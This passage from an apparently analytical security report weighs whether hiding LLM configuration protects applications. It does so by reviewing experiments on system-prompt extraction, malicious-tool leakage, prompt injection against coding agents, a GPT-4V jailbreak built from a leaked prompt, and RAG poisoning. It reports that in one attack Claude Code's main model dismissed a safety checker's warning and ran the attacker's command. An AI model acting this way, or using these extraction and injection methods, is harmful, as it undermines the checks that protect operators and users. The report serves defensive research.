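Swire also explains why secrecy often works less well in computing than in war. A hidden defence is most effective against the first attack, before anyone has learned about it. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms face repeated attacks that take little effort, and attackers learn from each one. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review of a draft, notes that Swire uses a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns per attack. An earlier draft of Swire's ideas, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer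 Security* (2001), also considers how attackers share what they learn.

On all of these measures, secrecy is a weak defence for a public chatbot. Attempts take little effort, the attacker can learn from each reply, and people share leaked prompts in public collections. Secrecy is more likely to work for a company's internal agent that outsiders can reach only by email, because an attacker may never see the agent's output and so may not know whether an attempt failed or why.

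Even a public chatbot differs from software that an attacker can buy and run at home. Aitel (2004), a security researcher, objected to Swire on a mailing list that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this may not be possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Most public LLM applications do, so their operators can record every attempt, limit the number of attempts and block suspicious users. Disclosure could weaken this advantage, because an attacker who knows the prompt and the schemas might be able to rehearse on an approximate copy, where the operator would not see the failed attempts.

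In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) argues that attackers often begin by mapping what an assistant can do, which tools it has and what it refuses, and that defenders who notice this can stop an attack early. Following NVIDIA's advice to limit what outputs reveal would slow this mapping and give defenders more chances to notice it. But Meiri works for Akamai, which was preparing to offer customers a detector for this kind of probing, and he gives no figures for how often it catches attackers or wrongly flags ordinary users. Most passengers who ask what the airline's agent can do just want help, and Meiri concedes that an attacker's individual questions may also appear harmless.

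A defender who learns that a secret is out can sometimes limit the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a military plan, which commanders can replace if they know the enemy has it. They add that computer systems rarely rely on this approach because it is hard to guarantee that anyone will discover the loss. The airline would have the same difficulty, since extracting a copy of its prompt would leave the original unchanged.

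### How detection changes the value of secrecy

Swire's model uses high or low ratings for these factors rather than numbers. The following calculation is this report's own and uses invented numbers to illustrate how the factors might combine.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. After a failed attempt, the operator catches and excludes the attacker with probability *d*. Otherwise the attacker tries again, with the same chances as before. If *P* is the chance of eventual success, then

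*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*P*

The first term is the chance of succeeding immediately. The second is the chance of failing, escaping detection and succeeding later. Solving for *P* gives

*P* = *p*/(*p* + *d* − *pd*)

Now suppose that knowing the configuration raises *p* from 0.02 to 0.10:

| Chance of exclusion after a failure (*d*) | Success without the configuration | Success with the configuration | Difference in percentage points |
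|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 69% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 18% | 14 |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 8 |

If the operator never catches anyone, every attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. Secrecy then only raises the average number of attempts from 10 to 50, which might discourage a person typing messages but not someone with an automated tool. If each failure carries a 5 percent chance of exclusion, secrecy reduces the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding from 69 percent to 29 percent. With the same two success rates per attempt, no other chance of exclusion would make this difference much larger. When detection is very reliable, secrecy prevents fewer successes because most attackers fail anyway.

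A limit on attempts has a similar effect. With ten attempts and no detection, the chance of at least one success is 18 percent without the configuration and 65 percent with it.

Better detection can also lower attackers' success rate more than secrecy does. If the airline publishes its configuration but raises *d* from 0.05 to 0.5, attackers succeed 18 percent of the time. If it keeps the configuration secret and leaves *d* at 0.05, they succeed 29 percent of the time.

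The calculation assumes exclusion is permanent. When *d* is 0.05, an attacker who can open five accounts in turn has an 82 percent chance of success even without the configuration. The calculation also assumes attackers learn nothing from failure, so Swire's *L* is zero. If failures reveal the configuration, *p* rises as the attack goes on and secrecy gives less protection.

An attacker could also try to learn the configuration before attacking. Suppose this takes ten questions, each with a 5 percent chance of getting the attacker excluded. The attacker then has a 41 percent chance of asking all ten without being excluded and then succeeding, compared with 29 percent for attacking immediately. Secrecy still helps the airline, because the attacker's chance would be 69 percent if the configuration were public. But if the questions pass as ordinary customer enquiries, the attacker's chance rises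 to 69 percent and secrecy doesn't protect the airline.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that knowing the configuration raises *p* at all.

### Copying by competitors

A company may want to hide its configuration even if disclosure would not help an attacker. Swire (2006) argues in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that the incentive to disclose depends on largely independent assessments of its effects on security and on competition. Kerckhoffs was concerned only with security and was content for neighbouring countries to copy the army's cipher, though a company that sold ciphers might have objected for competitive reasons.

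A prompt can represent months of testing, and a competitor who obtains it can reuse that work. The disclosure does harm even if no attack follows, and rewriting the prompt afterwards still leaves the competitor with a copy. Temporary secrecy is also more useful against competitors than against attackers, because a delay of six months sets a competitor back. A competitor may also need most of the text, which is harder to infer from the application's behavior than a single fact such as the refund limit.

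A prompt's commercial value is separate from whether security depends on hiding it, so a developer's decision to publish or hide a prompt is weak evidence about security. A developer may publish because it has little to lose commercially and enforces its important rules outside the prompt, or refuse only to protect its work from rivals. An airline can reasonably hide its prompt from competitors, but if publishing it would let customers collect refunds they are not owed, the airline needs to move the refund check into code whether or not it hides the prompt.

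## Experiments on extracting configuration

Since 2022, researchers have measured how much configuration outsiders can recover by using an application, mostly from system prompts. Their methods fall into five classes:

- Direct requests ask the model for its instructions.
- Optimised queries are requests that a program improves by testing them on a model.
- Multi-turn questioning spreads the request over a conversation.
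- Inference from normal outputs works the prompt out from replies to ordinary questions.
- Leakage through tool calls makes an agent pass its context to a tool that the attacker controls.

Reported recovery ranges from nearly everything to almost nothing. Some of this variation is real, since long prompts are harder to extract than short ones. The rest arises because experimenters defined success differently.

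### Early experiments on short prompts

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) directly asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, to reveal each of 35 prompts taken from OpenAI's page of example applications. The most effective of their three wordings of the request obtained the prompt in 23.6 percent of attempts, and the least effective in 2.9 percent.

A year later, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, had much more success, again with direct requests. They tested 11 models on three collections of prompts: 500 machine-written instructions, the opening messages of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and 153 prompts that give the model a role, such as food critic. They sent up to 105 requests for each prompt, which cost less than $1 on GPT-4. They counted a prompt as exactly recovered if all its sentences appeared in the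 attacker's best guess, and as approximately recovered if the guess contained at least 90 percent of the prompt's tokens in the right order.

Across the three collections, direct requests recovered an average of 86 percent of prompts from GPT-4 approximately and 63 percent exactly. The gap was sometimes much wider, as with the smallest Llama 2 chat model, where they recovered 77 percent of the role prompts approximately but only 14 percent exactly. These were easy conditions, since the prompts were short and the models had no defences.

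Other researchers tried to infer the prompt instead of requesting it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) reconstructed prompts from a model's probabilities for every possible next token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used the probabilities from several steps of a reply and extended the approach to hidden system messages. But many services do not reveal these probabilities, and a customer chatting with the airline's agent would see only text.

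Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model called output2prompt to reconstruct a prompt using only the text of 64 replies to it. On 1,000 short test prompts and a small Llama 2 chat model, the reconstructions scored 96.7 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, but only 21 percent matched exactly.

For system prompts, the 64 outputs came from four ordinary questions that a new customer might ask. An operator watching for suspicious requests would have little to notice. In the earlier calculation about detection, secrecy gave the airline no protection in this case, but that calculation assumed that the attacker learns the useful facts. A reconstruction with the right general meaning may not contain them.

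### Deciding whether an extraction is right

Someone who extracts a prompt from a commercial product usually has no way to check whether the model invented it. Many experimenters avoid this problem by giving a model a prompt themselves and comparing the extracted text with it, but their prompt may not resemble those in real products.

Prompts from public leak collections can make such tests more realistic. Collin Zhang and colleagues tested output2prompt on 29 leaked prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and on 1,000 prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of real apps. But a leaked copy may be incomplete. The collections also contain only prompts that someone managed to obtain, so they probably include too few of the prompts that are hardest to extract.

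An attacker who doesn't know a product's prompt can often tell a real prompt from an invented one by checking whether repeated extractions agree. Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 16,000 extractions to estimate from this agreement how much of the true prompt each one contained. When its confidence was at least 90 percent, it was right more than 90 percent of the time for every language model they plotted except Alpaca-7B, for which the figure was about 80 percent.

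The same team's test on Claude 3 Sonnet shows a weakness in this check. Their extractions agreed, but lacked three sentences from a version of the prompt that had been public for about a week. All three concerned contested opinions or stereotyping. The team suggests that Anthropic had since changed the prompt. That is plausible, but the extractions would also have agreed if the model had left out the same three sentences every time.

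Inference is also limited because different prompts can produce the same reply. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, use small open models to reconstruct prompts from a single reply. Their method can return several candidate prompts that all lead to similar replies. This is enough to copy the application's behavior, but it does not establish which rules the developer wrote.

Even when the true prompt is known, a high score may not mean that the extraction is accurate. Output2prompt's 96.7 is a cosine similarity, which is calculated by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring how closely the two lists point in the same direction. In the same tests, direct requests averaged 85.8 but recovered no prompt exactly.

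*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording, can score a false version of a prompt above an accurate one. In its example, the original prompt tells an agent to access a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do either scores 84 out of 100, while an accurate paraphrase scores 27.

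Their results on a prompt for a warehouse stock bot show that scores based on meaning can also mislead. One method, with a similarity score of 85, recovered the names of the bot's three functions and its rule for when stock falls below ten units, though it also added concerns, such as supplier reliability, that were not in the original. Another method scored 83 even though it obtained only a blank stock report and a statement that the bot lacked the information.

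The share of a prompt that an attacker recovers doesn't measure how useful the extraction is to them. Suppose the airline's system prompt is 100 words long and includes the sentence "Approve refunds of up to $200 without asking staff." If an attacker recovers everything except those nine words, the extraction contains 91 percent of the prompt, counting words as tokens. It passes the threshold for approximate recovery but doesn't reveal the refund limit. An attacker who recovers only that sentence scores 9 percent, which counts as a failure, although the sentence contains the limit a fraudster wants to know.

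### Code agents that extract prompts

In January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues reported in *Just Ask* that they had used a coding agent to extract configuration. They began with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which disclosed its own 6,973-token system prompt when asked directly. Claude Code then questioned its subagents, helper agents that handle parts of a task, and obtained their prompts after they initially refused.

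The team compared the prompt extracted from one subagent with a copy that others had taken from Claude Code's software package. The two had a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 and contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. This is good evidence that extraction can recover real security rules. But anyone could already find the prompt by examining the package, so hiding it from the chat would not have kept it secret.

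The team then built an automated extractor called JustAsk, in which an agent chooses from 14 single-message strategies and 14 multi-turn ones, and increasingly favours those that have worked. The agent had up to 20 attempts on each of 41 commercial models, which the team reached through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The team did not have the true prompts, so it measured how similar the extractions were to each other, both when the agent repeated a strategy and when it switched. An average similarity of at least 0.7 counted as success.

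By this measure, JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models. A single request was enough for 33 of them, and the other eight needed more than one turn. Models available only through their developer's service took an average of 4.8 turns, compared with 2.4 for models whose weights anyone can download.

Most of the extractions revealed much less than the success rate suggests. Zheng and colleagues classed 2 percent (one model, Grok) as verbatim. Another 29 percent had detailed structure and specific rules. The remaining 68 percent contained only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model could easily describe from its training.

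Some of these models may not have had a hidden prompt, since customers who call a model directly usually write the system prompt themselves. The answers about identity also point to training as the source. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of them never gave the right one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on text from other companies' models. A company is unlikely to put a rival's name in its own system prompt, so a model can consistently repeat something that did not come from its configuration.

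The team's tests with known prompts give a better idea of accuracy. Without defences, the similarity between the extracted prompt and the true one was 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.70 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the test on 41 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had a consistency score of 0.87 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.85. Consistency therefore seems to overstate accuracy, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts. The team found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and accuracy during multi-turn extraction, but this means that they rise together, not that they are equal. The team acknowledges that consistency measures agreement rather than accuracy.

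It is also unclear how much the agent gains by adapting. The team compared JustAsk with Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests, on a known prompt of 1,168 tokens. With three attempts, Raccoon did better on DeepSeek V3, by 0.95 to 0.75, and on Gemini Flash, by 0.94 to 0.81. The two were equal on Claude Sonnet 4, and JustAsk was slightly ahead on GPT-4o, by 0.73 to 0.70. In a separate test with ten attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, JustAsk scored 0.89, while an agent that picked strategies at random scored 0.87. Automation may help mainly by saving a person the work of questioning each application.

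Results also varied between products. With 15 attempts, JustAsk scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding tools whose published source code contains the true prompt. The team describes extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack and expects attackers to use what they learn about refusal rules and tools, but its experiments measure only the extraction.

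### Longer prompts and restricted outputs

Early experiments mostly used prompts of a few hundred tokens or fewer, and the attacker could read everything the model wrote. Many current applications have much longer prompts with tool schemas, procedures and guardrails. Agents may also show users only a final answer or an action, such as a click.

In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested an existing extraction method on 150 prompts in five levels of complexity. The simplest were about 100 tokens long and described only a role. GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the first four levels, and those in the fifth came from leak collections and deployed services and ran up to several thousand tokens. The method did worse as the prompts became more complex, and also when the experimenters hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer.

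The team then compared five existing methods with its own, ExtraHerO, which recovers a prompt section by section by asking questions over several turns, adjusting each query to fill gaps in what it has found. Because similarity scores can be misleading, the team also listed each prompt's important terms, such as its identity, operations and constraints, and counted how many appeared in the extracted text.

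On a GPT-4o chatbot, the existing methods recovered between 0.3 and 20 percent of these terms on average. Output2prompt, which had done very well on short prompts, had the lowest average. ExtraHerO recovered 31 percent, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so it did far better on some prompts than on others.

The team also tested six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a desktop computer. The attacker put the queries on a web page that the agent read, and could see only what the agent did or typed in response.

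| Agent | Terms recovered by the best existing method | Terms recovered by ExtraHerO | Similarity score for ExtraHerO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 0% | 77% | 82 |
| AppAgent | 7% | 33% | 83 |
| BrowserUse | 27% | 27% | 86 |
| SeeAct | 0% | 4% | 78 |
| Agent-S | 9% | 35% | 87 |
| UFO | 3% | 17% | 79 |

The similarity scores are all between 78 and 87, but the share of terms recovered ranges from 4 to 77 percent. For SeeAct, Li and colleagues blame the length of the tool descriptions, which contain far more detail than the extraction captured. Long documentation, which developers write to help the model, may therefore also make a complete copy harder to obtain.

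Counting terms is a better guide than overall similarity, but it still gives the airline's refund limit no more weight than the agent's job title, and it does not penalise invented additions. Both the chatbot and the agents used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models could give different results in either direction.

The study includes a small test of whether extraction helps a later attack. Prompt injection succeeded against the chatbot 13 percent of the time without an extracted prompt, and between 41 and 77 percent of the time with one, depending on the extraction method. But the experimenters also changed the wording of the injection. The success rate rose to 41 percent even with extractions from output2prompt, which had recovered almost none of the important terms. Much of the increase may therefore come from the new wording rather than from knowledge of the configuration.

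### Leakage through tool calls

An attacker can also obtain configuration without questioning the application. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) studied attackers who publish a malicious tool on a platform where users find tools for their agents. If a user installs the tool, the agent may choose it for a task and include parts of its context in the call. The tool's code can then send that context to the attacker.

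The experiment tried to extract the user's current request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools, but not the system prompt. Only the tool list is configuration; the other two are user data. The team trained a model to write tool names and descriptions that would lead an agent to choose the tool and pass it this information. They then tested these names and descriptions on 200 simulated users, whose tasks and tools came from a public benchmark.

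The paper reports how many tool names leaked in the cases where the agent chose the malicious tool. Multiplying this by how often the agent chose it gives the average recovery across all users:

| Model behind the agent | Chose the malicious tool | Tool names recovered when chosen | Tool names recovered overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 87% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 92% | 61% |
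| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 84% | 71% |

The attack transferred well to models from another company, although the team had trained it only against Qwen-3-8B. Jia and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully. In *Just Ask*, by contrast, some of the most advanced models were the most resistant to requests for their prompts. A model that resists such requests could still reveal its tools in a tool call that looks like part of its work.

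The attack was less successful in a more realistic setting. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 20 tools, one of them malicious, and chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. This test targeted information in the agent's memory, not its tool list. When the agent chose the malicious tool, the text it sent had a similarity of 0.77 to the target text. Counting the other 78 cases as zero gives an average of about 0.17.

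An attacker who recovers only a tool's name learns less than one who recovers its schema. The attacker could probably look up the schema of a tool from a public platform, but the name of a tool that a company built for itself might reveal little more than the tool's purpose.

This attack works only if the user has already installed the attacker's tool. In MITRE's terms, it is closer to discovery after a compromise than to reconnaissance before one. It could help an attacker with a foothold in an agent find more valuable tools to misuse, but it does not help an outsider without access. A developer who monitors the chat for suspicious questions would miss the attack because the attacker never asks any.

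### Identifying retrieval sources

None of these three 2026 studies measured how well an outsider can identify an application's retrieval sources. MITRE rates the technique as Demonstrated, but the rating includes no success rate.

The results for system prompts are a poor guide to how much of the airline's handbook an attacker could extract, because the context holds only the passages retrieved for the passenger's question. After a question about a cancelled flight, even a perfect copy of the context would contain nothing from the handbook's pages on lost luggage. An attacker who wanted the whole handbook would have to ask about every topic it covers.

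Identifying a source may take less effort than copying it but is harder to confirm. If the agent correctly explains the airline's public fare rules, it might have retrieved them, or the model might have learned them in training. A correct answer about when staff waive a fee is stronger evidence of an internal handbook, though the model could also have guessed a common policy. To measure how well outsiders can tell the difference, experimenters would need to run the same application with and without a particular document, then record how often people who see only the replies correctly identify the version they are using. Li and colleagues note that an application may also hide its retrieval logs from users, which would deprive an attacker of the most direct evidence.

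A malicious tool could avoid these difficulties by copying an agent's documents without getting the model to reveal them. According to Jia and colleagues, agents typically keep their knowledge bases in files or databases, which a tool that inherits the agent's permissions may be able to read. Whether this works depends on file permissions and encryption, which a developer can control without relying on the model to withhold information.

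## Experiments on whether disclosure helps a later attack

In the small test by Li and colleagues, prompt injections succeeded more often with an extracted system prompt, but the experimenters also changed the wording of the injections, so the extracted prompt may not explain the increase. Other studies have carried an attack from extraction through to real damage, and a few have varied what the attacker knows.

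### A two-phase attack on six coding agents

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, attacked six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They first extracted the agents' internal prompts, a phase they call reconnaissance. They then used what they had learned to try to make each agent run an attacker's command on the programmer's computer.

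They assume that the attacker can run the same version of the agent as the victim, which is easy if the agent is sold to the public. The vendor gives every customer the same internal prompt, so an attacker who extracts it from their own copy also knows the victim's. They also assume that the victim has connected the agent to an outside tool that the attacker controls, and cite a survey of MCP registries as evidence that this is realistic.

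Their extraction method made an agent disclose its prompt in its calls to the attacker's tool, not in its chat replies. To measure accuracy, they built imitation agents by giving five models the leaked prompts in a public collection. The extracted text's average similarity to the reference prompt ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 out of 1, depending on the agent. None of the nine comparison methods averaged 0.70 or higher on any agent.

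The method's advantage was sometimes much smaller when measured by how closely it matched the exact wording. On the imitation of Claude Code, it scored 0.647 on a measure of edit distance, where lower is better, while the best comparison method scored 0.655.

The team then tested 25 pairs, each combining a real agent with a model. They did not have the true prompts, so they pooled every sentence that any method had obtained and calculated the share each method had found, using its best result from ten attempts. The new method had the highest share on 18 pairs. No method obtained anything on five others, four of which used GPT-5. Older methods did better on the remaining two, both of which used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

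In the second phase, the attacker's tool carried hostile text in both its description and the result it returned. The team used one template for all six agents, but took the name of each agent's built-in tool for running commands and its developer's formatting from the leaked prompts. They also changed wording that a particular agent tended to refuse.

Each test began with an ordinary request to write a maze game, and the team made at most ten attempts per pair. On the older releases, the attack succeeded at least 20 percent of the time on every pair. The 25 rates average 73 percent.

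Claude Code had a second, smaller model that checked commands before they ran. In one attack that the team describes in detail, this model flagged the command as unsafe, but the main model dismissed the warning and ran the command. A check that could block the command would have stopped this attack whether or not the attacker knew about the check.

### Results on later releases

In a 2026 revision, the team repeated the attack on newer releases of every agent except Copilot, which had stopped accepting new individual subscriptions. With the newest models, the attack never succeeded on Claude Code and succeeded at most 30 percent of the time on Cursor. It still succeeded every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on Cline with Grok 4.20.

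Both the agents and the models had changed, but the team also ran some of the older models in the newer releases. Anthropic's Sonnet models give the fullest comparison:

| Agent | Sonnet 4, older release | Sonnet 4, newer release | Sonnet 4.5, older release | Sonnet 4.5, newer release | Sonnet 4.6, newer release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Windsurf | 60% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
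| Cursor | 100% | 10% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 60% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate fell sharply on Cursor and Claude Code even though the model stayed the same, so something in the agents must have changed. The newer release made little difference on Cline and Windsurf, since a 10-point change is only one attempt in ten.

Xie and colleagues credit a redesign of Cursor and Claude Code, which now show the model only the names of its tools, not their descriptions, so hostile text in a description doesn't reach the model. They call this the decisive defence and write that agents without it remain exposed whichever model they use. Their results contradict the second claim, because Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 resisted every attempt on Cline and Windsurf, which had no such redesign. Changing the model was enough to stop this attack, although some newer models from other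 companies did not resist it.

The redesign hides text from the model, but the attacker wrote the hostile description and already knows what it contains. Suppose the airline's agent could also call a hotel company's booking tool. Showing the model only the tool's name would protect it from hostile text in the description, but a fraudster could learn the airline's refund limit as easily as before. The lower success rates on Cursor and Claude Code are therefore evidence for closing a route into the model, but are not evidence about the effect of hiding configuration.

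The vendors may also have changed other things between releases. The paper reports extraction results only for the older models, so it is unclear how well the attacker's knowledge matched the newer releases.

### How much the leaked prompts contributed

The study's three research questions are how well the extraction method works on imitation agents, how well it works on real products, and whether the two-channel attack outperforms other attacks. None of them involves comparing an attacker who has the leaked prompt with one who does not.

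Xie and colleagues nevertheless call extraction a prerequisite for the two attacks they describe in detail. One of these attacks targeted Cursor running GPT-5 and succeeded 90 percent of the time, even though no method had extracted anything from that combination. The team presumably used a prompt it had obtained from Cursor running a different model. The attacker therefore didn't need to extract anything from the exact system under attack, but knowing Cursor's prompt may still have helped.

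Elsewhere in the paper, two comparisons come close to testing this. In one, the team adapted an attack from AgentDojo, a public set of security tests for agents, but the attack never succeeded on the older releases. It probably used no leaked details, but it also had different wording and put all its text in the tool description, so any of these differences could explain why it failed.

In the other comparison, the team put the content of its own attack into the tool description alone. This version succeeded on an average of 10 percent of attempts across the 25 pairs, compared with 73 percent for the two-channel version. Both versions had much the same content, presumably including the leaked details, so most of the success came from where the attacker put the text. The leaked details could still have helped, because they might have mattered more in the two-channel version.

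The tailoring was also fairly light. A user could perhaps learn the name of a command tool by watching the agent work, and the public collection already included prompts for all six agents. To measure what the leaked details added, the team could have repeated the two-channel attack without them. This would have taken 250 more attempts, ten for each of the 25 pairs.

The study suggests how disclosure might help an attacker choose a target. In the extracted prompts, Trae and Cline had explicit restrictions on running commands, and Cursor had no comparable rule. The team uses this to explain why the attack worked better on Cursor. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time on Cursor and 20 percent on each of the other two, which fits the explanation. But with the other models that Cursor shared with them, the difference was never more than 20 percentage points. An attacker could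 also have found the weakest agent by trying all three.

### A jailbreak built from a leaked prompt

An older study did withhold the system prompt from the attacker. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, name the public figures in 100 photographs. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse this. Neither a plain request nor a standard jailbreak ever worked.

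The team extracted GPT-4V's system prompt and had GPT-4 turn it into jailbreaks and revise those that failed. With one of these jailbreaks, GPT-4V gave a real person's name for 59 percent of the photographs. The team counted wrong names as successes, but 52 percent of the answers were correct. After people improved the jailbreak by hand, the model gave a name for 99 percent.

The jump from 0 to 99 percent may not be due to the leaked prompt alone. The standard and improved jailbreaks shared some techniques, but the improved one also used a technique that the standard one lacked.

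The better evidence comes from a separate test, in which the method produced a working jailbreak within two rounds 27 percent of the time with the system prompt and never without it. This direct comparison suggests that the wording of a system prompt can help an attacker a great deal.

Wu and colleagues describe the test without the prompt in two sentences and do not give the number of attempts. If the true success rate were 27 percent in both conditions, five attempts would all fail about 21 percent of the time, and ten would all fail about 4 percent of the time. Another part of the paper gives the success rate with the prompt as about 39 percent, without explaining the difference from 27 percent.

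It is also unclear why the leaked prompt helped. It may have revealed specific weaknesses in GPT-4V's rules or given GPT-4 a useful example of how system prompts are worded. Giving GPT-4 another product's prompt would have helped separate these explanations. The team reports that a paraphrase of the real prompt could also work, so an attacker may not need an exact copy.

### Correct, wrong and missing details

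It matters whether an attacker who lacks a fact can leave it out or has to guess. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two facts, the user's name and the model's name. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task with an attack. In each attack, the agent works with content that contains a hostile message claiming to come from the user. The message used the real names, used wrong ones, or referred only to "the model" and "the user".

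Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, repeated the comparison on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with attacks that tried to steal personal data. Both teams used GPT-4o and got these success rates:

| Details in the hostile message | AgentDojo | Banking tasks, data theft |
|---|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong user name | 23.2% | 11.1% |
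| Wrong model name | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Correct user name | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model name | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both names correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |

In the original experiment, knowing both names raised the success rate by only 1.9 points, but getting either one wrong cut it roughly in half. An attacker who guessed the user's name would need to be right about 99 percent of the time to do as well as one who left it out. Hiding the names would therefore barely hinder a careful attacker, though it could defeat one who guesses.

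On the banking tasks, correct names helped more and wrong names did little harm. Correct names raised the success rate by 4.1 points, a relative increase of about a third. But the main banking experiment paired 16 tasks with four versions of the attack, for 64 combinations. If the comparison of names used the same combinations, the gain is only two or three more successes.

Neither name is part of the configuration, and a user's name is much less informative than a tool schema. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attacker might also know how the agent calls its tools, but they did not vary this. They found that the wording of the attack had a larger effect. Choosing the most effective of four attack messages for each task raised the success rate by about 10 points over always using the best single message. On the banking tasks, the same strategy added 2.5 points.

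*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) also suggests that some facts about the target hardly matter. It reports prompt injections against coding editors under five wordings of the user's request. Between 17 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded with each wording, so an attacker would have gained little from knowing in advance what the user would type. The way the attacker framed the malicious instruction did affect the success rate.

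### Knowledge of retrieval systems and defences

For retrieval sources, *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks with and without reconnaissance. The attacker adds one false document to the store an application retrieves text from, to try to make the application give a particular wrong answer. With reconnaissance, the attacker asks the application six questions before writing the document, to learn what it currently answers, which sources it trusts and where it says its evidence is incomplete.

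The team used 100 questions from each of three public datasets and varied only the conversation available to the attacker. The attacker had either the real conversation with the application, no conversation, or a fixed, generic conversation that contained nothing about the target.

| Dataset | Real reconnaissance | No reconnaissance | Generic conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82% | 73% | 75% |
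| HotpotQA | 82% | 77% | 81% |
| MS MARCO | 40% | 41% | 47% |
| All 300 questions | 68.0% | 63.7% | 67.7% |

None of the differences within a dataset was statistically significant. The largest, 9 points on Natural Questions, had a p-value of 0.078, which means a difference at least this large would arise about 8 percent of the time if reconnaissance had no effect. In the bottom row, which adds up the published results, real reconnaissance beat no reconnaissance by about 4 points but beat the generic conversation by only one success in 300.

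The generic conversation controls for the benefit of having any conversation to imitate. If the attacker gained mainly from facts about the target, the generic conversation should have done worse. However, the samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from those facts, and Zhao and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

Preparation that required no knowledge of the target had an effect at least as large. The attacker tested and revised each document on local models that differed from the target model. Without these tests, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 82 to 72 percent, so an attacker can benefit from testing on a system that is not a copy of the target.

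Every attacker in the experiment also knew from the start that the application would read a document they could write, which was probably the fact that mattered most. In every condition, the false document was among the five passages retrieved for at least 95 percent of questions, so attackers had little to gain from knowing how the retriever worked. In NVIDIA's example, by contrast, the attacker first had to discover that the application read a developer forum.

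Knowledge of the retriever can matter more when an attacker has to design an input for that specific retriever. *Visual Inception* (2026) covers attacks on recommendation agents that store images in memory. The attacker subtly alters an image so that the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. Retrieval depends on an encoder, a model that converts each image into a list of numbers. The experiment used three encoders.

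Attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time on average when the attacker designed the image for the encoder the agent used, and 69 percent when the attacker designed it for one of the other two. Images designed to work on all three encoders succeeded 78 percent of the time on average. Keeping the encoder secret would therefore lower the success rate by only about 3 percentage points if the attacker knew the three candidates. This fits Shannon's account of secret designs, since the attacker had only three to consider.

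The attacker's knowledge of users' requests had a larger effect. The attack succeeded 82 percent of the time when the attacker's expected queries completely matched the real ones, but 61 percent when only 30 percent overlapped. An airline could hide its retriever, but it would have trouble hiding what passengers ask about, since most want to change a flight, find a bag or get a refund.

There is less evidence on attackers who know about a defence. Xie and colleagues found that two scanners flagged their malicious tool on all six coding agents, but the team had not tried to disguise it. Their study does not show whether an attacker who adapted to the scanners could evade them.

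*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) includes such a test in a different setting, where the attacker corrupts a model's training data. The attacker knew roughly what the detector looked for and changed the data to remove it. Two of the altered attacks still worked, and the detector caught both. But in one case the detector's margin fell from 0.333 to 0.044, so partial knowledge brought the attacker close to evading detection. The attacker did not know the detector's final rule, and the experiment did not test whether knowing it would have been enough to evade detection.

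### Reconnaissance in a multi-stage attack

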